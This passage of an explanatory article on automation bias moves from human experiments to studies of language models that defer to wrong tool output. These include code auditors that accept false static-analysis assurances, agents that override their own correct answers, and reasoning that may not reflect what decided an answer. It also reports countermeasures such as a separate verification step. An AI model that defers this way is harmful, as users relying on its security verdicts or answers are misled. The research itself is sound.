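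Weak contradicting evidence causes the opposite problem. If the evaluations had been vague, nearly everyone might have followed the score whichever source it came from, and the two sources would again have looked alike. The false engine fire is an extreme case. Every pilot shut the engine down, so compliance could not have been any higher, even if pilots trusted a machine more than a human adviser.

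Strong evidence makes it clearer, though, when following advice is a mistake. Skitka's gauges were always right, so students were wrong whenever they followed a false directive. Moderate evidence leaves more room to detect a difference between sources, but it also makes following the advice more reasonable. Researchers can get both advantages by varying the strength of the evidence and measuring how much it takes to make people abandon each source.

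Alon-Barkat and Busuioc did use two levels of conflict in studies 1 and 2, and the level made no major difference. This may be because both levels set the same test for someone who takes an average of the two sources. Suppose a participant treats a bad evaluation as a 4, a middling one as a 6 and a good one as an 8, and gives the score a weight of *w* and the evaluation a weight of 1 − *w*. In the milder conflict, the teacher with the low score gets

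4*w* + 6(1 − *w*) = 6 − 2*w*

and the teacher with the bad evaluation gets

6*w* + 4(1 − *w*) = 4 + 2*w*

The participant lets the low-scored teacher go only if 6 − 2*w* is smaller than 4 + 2*w*, which requires the weight *w* to be above 0.5. In the sharper conflict, the two totals are 8 − 4*w* and 4 + 4*w*. The distance between the sources doubles, but *w* must still be above 0.5.

### What a forced choice leaves out

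The same calculation shows a limit of the forced choice, which records only which source had more influence and not by how much. If people gave the experts' score a weight of 0.2 and the algorithm's score a weight of 0.4, the algorithm would have twice as much influence as the experts, but every participant would still side with the evaluations, so adherence would be zero in both groups.

A rating scale can detect influence too weak to change a decision. The pathologists in Rosbach's study gave an AI model's predictions nearly as much weight as their own estimates, although the predictions rarely turned a correct answer into a wrong one. Participants in the Dutch surveys could have rated each teacher before choosing one. Comparing those ratings would have shown whether the algorithm influenced people's opinions more than the experts did.

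A forced choice also removes options that careful people often use. A real school board that received a glowing evaluation and a score of 4 could ask how the score was produced, observe another lesson or extend the trial period. Participants who would have done any of these had to pick a teacher instead. We can't tell whether this raises or lowers adherence. Some people who would have asked for more information may have sided with the evaluations because that seemed safer, which would make the public look more resistant to the score than it is. Others may have followed the score for the same reason.

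Alon-Barkat and Busuioc defend the forced choice on the grounds that it makes people reveal which source they rely on when they can't satisfy both. Without it, many participants would probably have asked for more information, and the researchers would have learned little about how they would eventually decide. The choice was also plausible in their scenario, because the school could keep only two of its three new teachers. Asking for ratings instead has its own weakness, because people can rate two incompatible recommendations highly, as the investment study by Pal and colleagues showed.

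## Language models as the ones who must choose

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, increasingly act on the output of other software. A model may run a web search, hand a calculation to another program or read a report from a code checker. If a tool's output conflicts with other evidence, the model is in the pilot's position and the tool is the automated aid.

Researchers can control this test more tightly with language models than with people. Someone who sees the same scan with and without a wrong suggestion may remember it, which is why Rosbach's pathologists waited at least two weeks between readings. In these experiments, a model carries nothing over from one trial to the next unless the researchers put it in the prompt, so they can present one case hundreds of times and change only the advice or the name of its source.

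Repeating a test a thousand times on one model is more like repeating it on one person than surveying a thousand people. How far a result generalises depends on how many models and cases the researchers used.

### A code auditor and its tool

In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) had eleven model configurations from four companies audit short pieces of computer code called functions. The functions came in pairs, one with a known security flaw and one in which programmers had fixed it. For each function, the model had to finish with a verdict of "vulnerable" or "safe".

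The models received the code along with notes from a static-analysis tool, which inspects code without running it. For flawed functions, Liu and Gao wrote false assurances that a necessary check was present, and for fixed functions, they wrote false alarms that one was missing. The full code, in the same prompt, contradicted these notes. A false assurance cited a specific line that did not contain the check.

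The baseline was the same model's verdict on the same function with true notes about the same operations. Deepseek-chat recognised 75% of 83 flawed functions with true notes and 64% with false assurances. On 67 fixed functions, its accuracy rose from 67% with true notes to 79% with false alarms. Models typically responded to a false alarm by quoting the check that was supposedly missing and then dismissing the alarm.

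Accuracy can hide deference in a model that leans strongly one way. A model that calls nearly everything vulnerable will find most flaws whatever the notes contain. Liu and Gao therefore also measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards its own claim:

assurance shift = P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes), for flawed functions

alarm shift = P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true notes), for fixed functions

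asymmetry = assurance shift − alarm shift

Suppose a model calls 20% of flawed functions safe when the notes are true and 35% with false assurances, a shift of +0.15. Suppose it also calls 40% of fixed functions vulnerable when the notes are true and 35% with false alarms, a shift of −0.05. The asymmetry is the first shift minus the second, or 0.20.

Liu and Gao devised this measure after seeing results from four configurations, so they wrote down a prediction and tested it on seven new models. On average, false assurances moved verdicts towards "safe" by 0.11, and false alarms moved them away from "vulnerable" by 0.06. The mean asymmetry was 0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.24), and it was positive for six of the seven models. If a model already flags most functions, a false alarm can move its verdicts only slightly further towards "vulnerable", which can inflate the asymmetry. But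 this limit can't explain why false alarms moved verdicts in the opposite direction.

### How much of this was over-reliance

The code showed that each false note was wrong, much as the gauges in Skitka's simulator showed when the aid was wrong. But Skitka's students knew that the aid could fail. The standard prompt here described the tool's analysis as exact for the function's code, so some of the deference may have been obedience to the prompt.

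The prompt also described assurances as conditions guaranteed on every path through the code, while an alarm meant only that the function itself did not guarantee something, though another part of the program might. A true assurance is therefore more conclusive than a true alarm, and a careful reader would have some reason to respond more strongly to the assurance.

The 11-point fall for deepseek-chat also overstates the harm relative to having no notes, because the true notes on a flawed function included the real concern. Relevant true notes had raised the model's detection of flaws by about six points over no notes. If that gain applies to these 83 functions, roughly half of the fall came from losing a useful warning.

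There is better evidence that the models often failed to check assurances they could have refuted. In its audits, deepseek-chat disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances. These figures come from a search for telltale wording, which probably undercounts both. When the researchers asked the model to check each claim separately, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. It also refuted 45% of the true alarms but only 2% of the true assurances, so some of its apparent skill at catching false alarms may have been a general readiness to reject alarms.

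### Countermeasures that did and didn't hold up

Liu and Gao tried eight ways of changing how the notes reached the model. Rewording each assurance as something "to verify" looked most promising at first, raising deepseek-chat's accuracy under false assurances from 64% to 82%. On new functions, however, accuracy rose only from 38% to 45%, a difference that could easily be chance. Liu and Gao had picked the best of several strategies using the same functions they used to measure its benefit, which tends to exaggerate that benefit.

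Printing the cited line of code beside each note didn't help, even though the line contradicted the false assurance. Making the contradiction as prominent as the advice, which Skitka had suggested for people, was not enough for these models.

Checking the notes in a separate step worked better. One call to the model compared every claim with the code, and a second call did the audit with the refuted claims listed as contradicted. In a test on 300 new pairs, with the hypothesis fixed beforehand, this raised deepseek-chat's accuracy under false assurances from 54% to 66%, without lowering it under true notes. Accuracy for a second model, Alibaba's qwen-plus, rose from 78% to 84%, but the increase was not statistically significant. Two other methods helped less in development. One removed the refuted claims without mentioning them. The other had the model commit to a verdict before it saw the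 notes, which is the counterpart of asking people for a first answer.

### When the model could answer without the tool

A model's own unaided answer can also serve as the contradicting evidence, as a doctor's reading of a scan does. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models tools with deliberately corrupted output. Adopting wrong output doesn't by itself establish over-reliance, so the paper also calculated an override rate, which is how often a model adopted the wrong output on questions it had answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts.

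When web search results contained plausible errors, the models adopted 68% of the wrong answers overall and 56% on questions they could answer unaided. When the errors came from a program that ran calculations, they adopted 36% and 34%. In a smaller search test, four more advanced models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, had override rates between 33% and 40%.

Even an override can be reasonable. The models solved about 85% of the calculations unaided, while six of them averaged 99.8% with an uncorrupted tool, so a model that sided with such a tool in every disagreement would nearly always be right. The less plausible errors are stronger evidence of automation bias. Models adopted about a quarter of the calculations that were wrong by a factor of at least two, and about one in eight search answers that were unrelated to the question, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor.

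When two Qwen models adopted a tool's wrong calculation, their written reasoning still mentioned a conflict at least 88% of the time and the correct value at least 64% of the time. This looks like the strong form of automation bias, but a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what determined its answer.

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found a related gap between how models judge answers and how they use them. In logic problems, twelve models rejected wrong answers when asked only to judge them, but adopted 93% to 100% of those same answers when solving the problem. Because the judging took place in a separate trial, the models may not have repeated the check while solving, so the result doesn't show that they weighed a rejection and overruled it.

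### An algorithm or a human expert

In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) compared models' stated trust with their choices. In mid-2024, they asked eight models to rate their trust in a human expert and in an algorithm, from 1 to 100, for 27 tasks such as piloting a plane or recommending music. Every model rated human experts higher on average, by 5 to 31 points.

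For six of the tasks, the researchers then had each model bet $100 on either an expert or an algorithm to predict the next case. The model first saw ten past predictions from each, together with the true outcomes. One predictor was 90% accurate and the other 50%, and the expert and the algorithm were each the more accurate one in half of the trials. Models still bet on the algorithm more often in all six tasks, and about 70% of the time when the task was to predict student performance or reoffending. When the researchers labelled both predictors as algorithms, the models as a group showed no consistent preference.

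In January 2026, Bo and colleagues repeated the experiment with six newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Converting their regression coefficients into probabilities for a typical task gives the following chances of betting on the better predictor:

| Models | Human expert was better | Algorithm was better |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller, 2024 | 31% | 78% |
| Larger, 2024 | 68% | 97% |
| Smaller, 2026 rerun | 93% | 98% |
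| Larger, 2026 rerun | 96% | 99.6% |

In the newer models, the preference for betting on algorithms had shrunk and was no longer clearly distinguishable from chance (p = 0.06). Their stated trust had shifted toward algorithms. Average ratings for algorithms and experts were now close to equal, but every model rated the algorithm above the expert more often than chance would predict. These models favoured algorithms more in their ratings than in their bets, the reverse of the 2024 pattern.

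The bets can be judged against the track records, which show which source is the better bet. The ratings have no such benchmark because the models received no information about performance, so a gap between the two measures is not necessarily a contradiction. But the 2024 ratings would have badly mispredicted the bets, which is a good reason to test what models choose as well as what they state. The reversal within two years also means that a finding about one generation of models may not hold for the next.

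### Whether "automation bias" is the right name

The behaviour fits the usual definitions of automation bias, including the one in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and researchers can score a model for it exactly as they would score a pilot. Liu and Gao use the term for what they study. Kawada and Kellis are more cautious and describe the harm that wrong advice does to capable models as an analogue of automation bias.

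The causes that psychologists propose for automation bias in people may not apply to language models. A student in the simulator saved effort by not looking away from the joystick, but a model processes the whole prompt whether or not its answer uses it. A model might still do something similar to saving effort in the reasoning it writes out. Liu and Gao suggest that an alarm prompts a search for the missing check while an assurance ends the search, though they say their study doesn't demonstrate this. They also say that models trained to agree with users may accept reassuring statements more readily.

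Shared responsibility is even harder to apply to language models. If researchers told a model that it alone was responsible for the verdict, its answers might change, but that would show only that the wording affects them, not that the model had previously been leaving the work to a teammate.

In 2024, models rated human experts more favourably than algorithms but tended to bet on the algorithms. If they believed computers were superior, we would expect their ratings to favour algorithms too, so we also can't assume that this belief explains why they defer. Bo and colleagues warn against inferring that models have preferences, and treat the biases as features of the text models generate. They suggest that training models to use software tools may have contributed to the biases, but they didn't test this.

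It is also uncertain how much of the deference is specific to automation. Kawada and Kellis found that nine models adopted a wrong value more often when it came from a tool than when it came from a user. The models also adopted it more often when the user wrote "my calculator showed" than when the user wrote "I believe the answer is". But a calculator usually deserves more trust than a belief, so this preference isn't necessarily a bias. When Yang and colleagues moved corrupted search results from a tool's output to a user's message, adoption barely changed, at 75% and 77%. For corrupted calculations, it fell from 40% to 2%, although the models' access to tools also changed.

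For now, "over-reliance" is the safer word, because it describes what a model did with the evidence without assuming a cause. Researchers could use Liu and Gao's materials to test more directly whether automation matters. They could present the same false assurances, with the same claimed accuracy, once as the output of a static-analysis tool and once as a human reviewer's notes. If verdicts shifted equally in both cases, the models would be deferring to assurances in general rather than to tools in particular.
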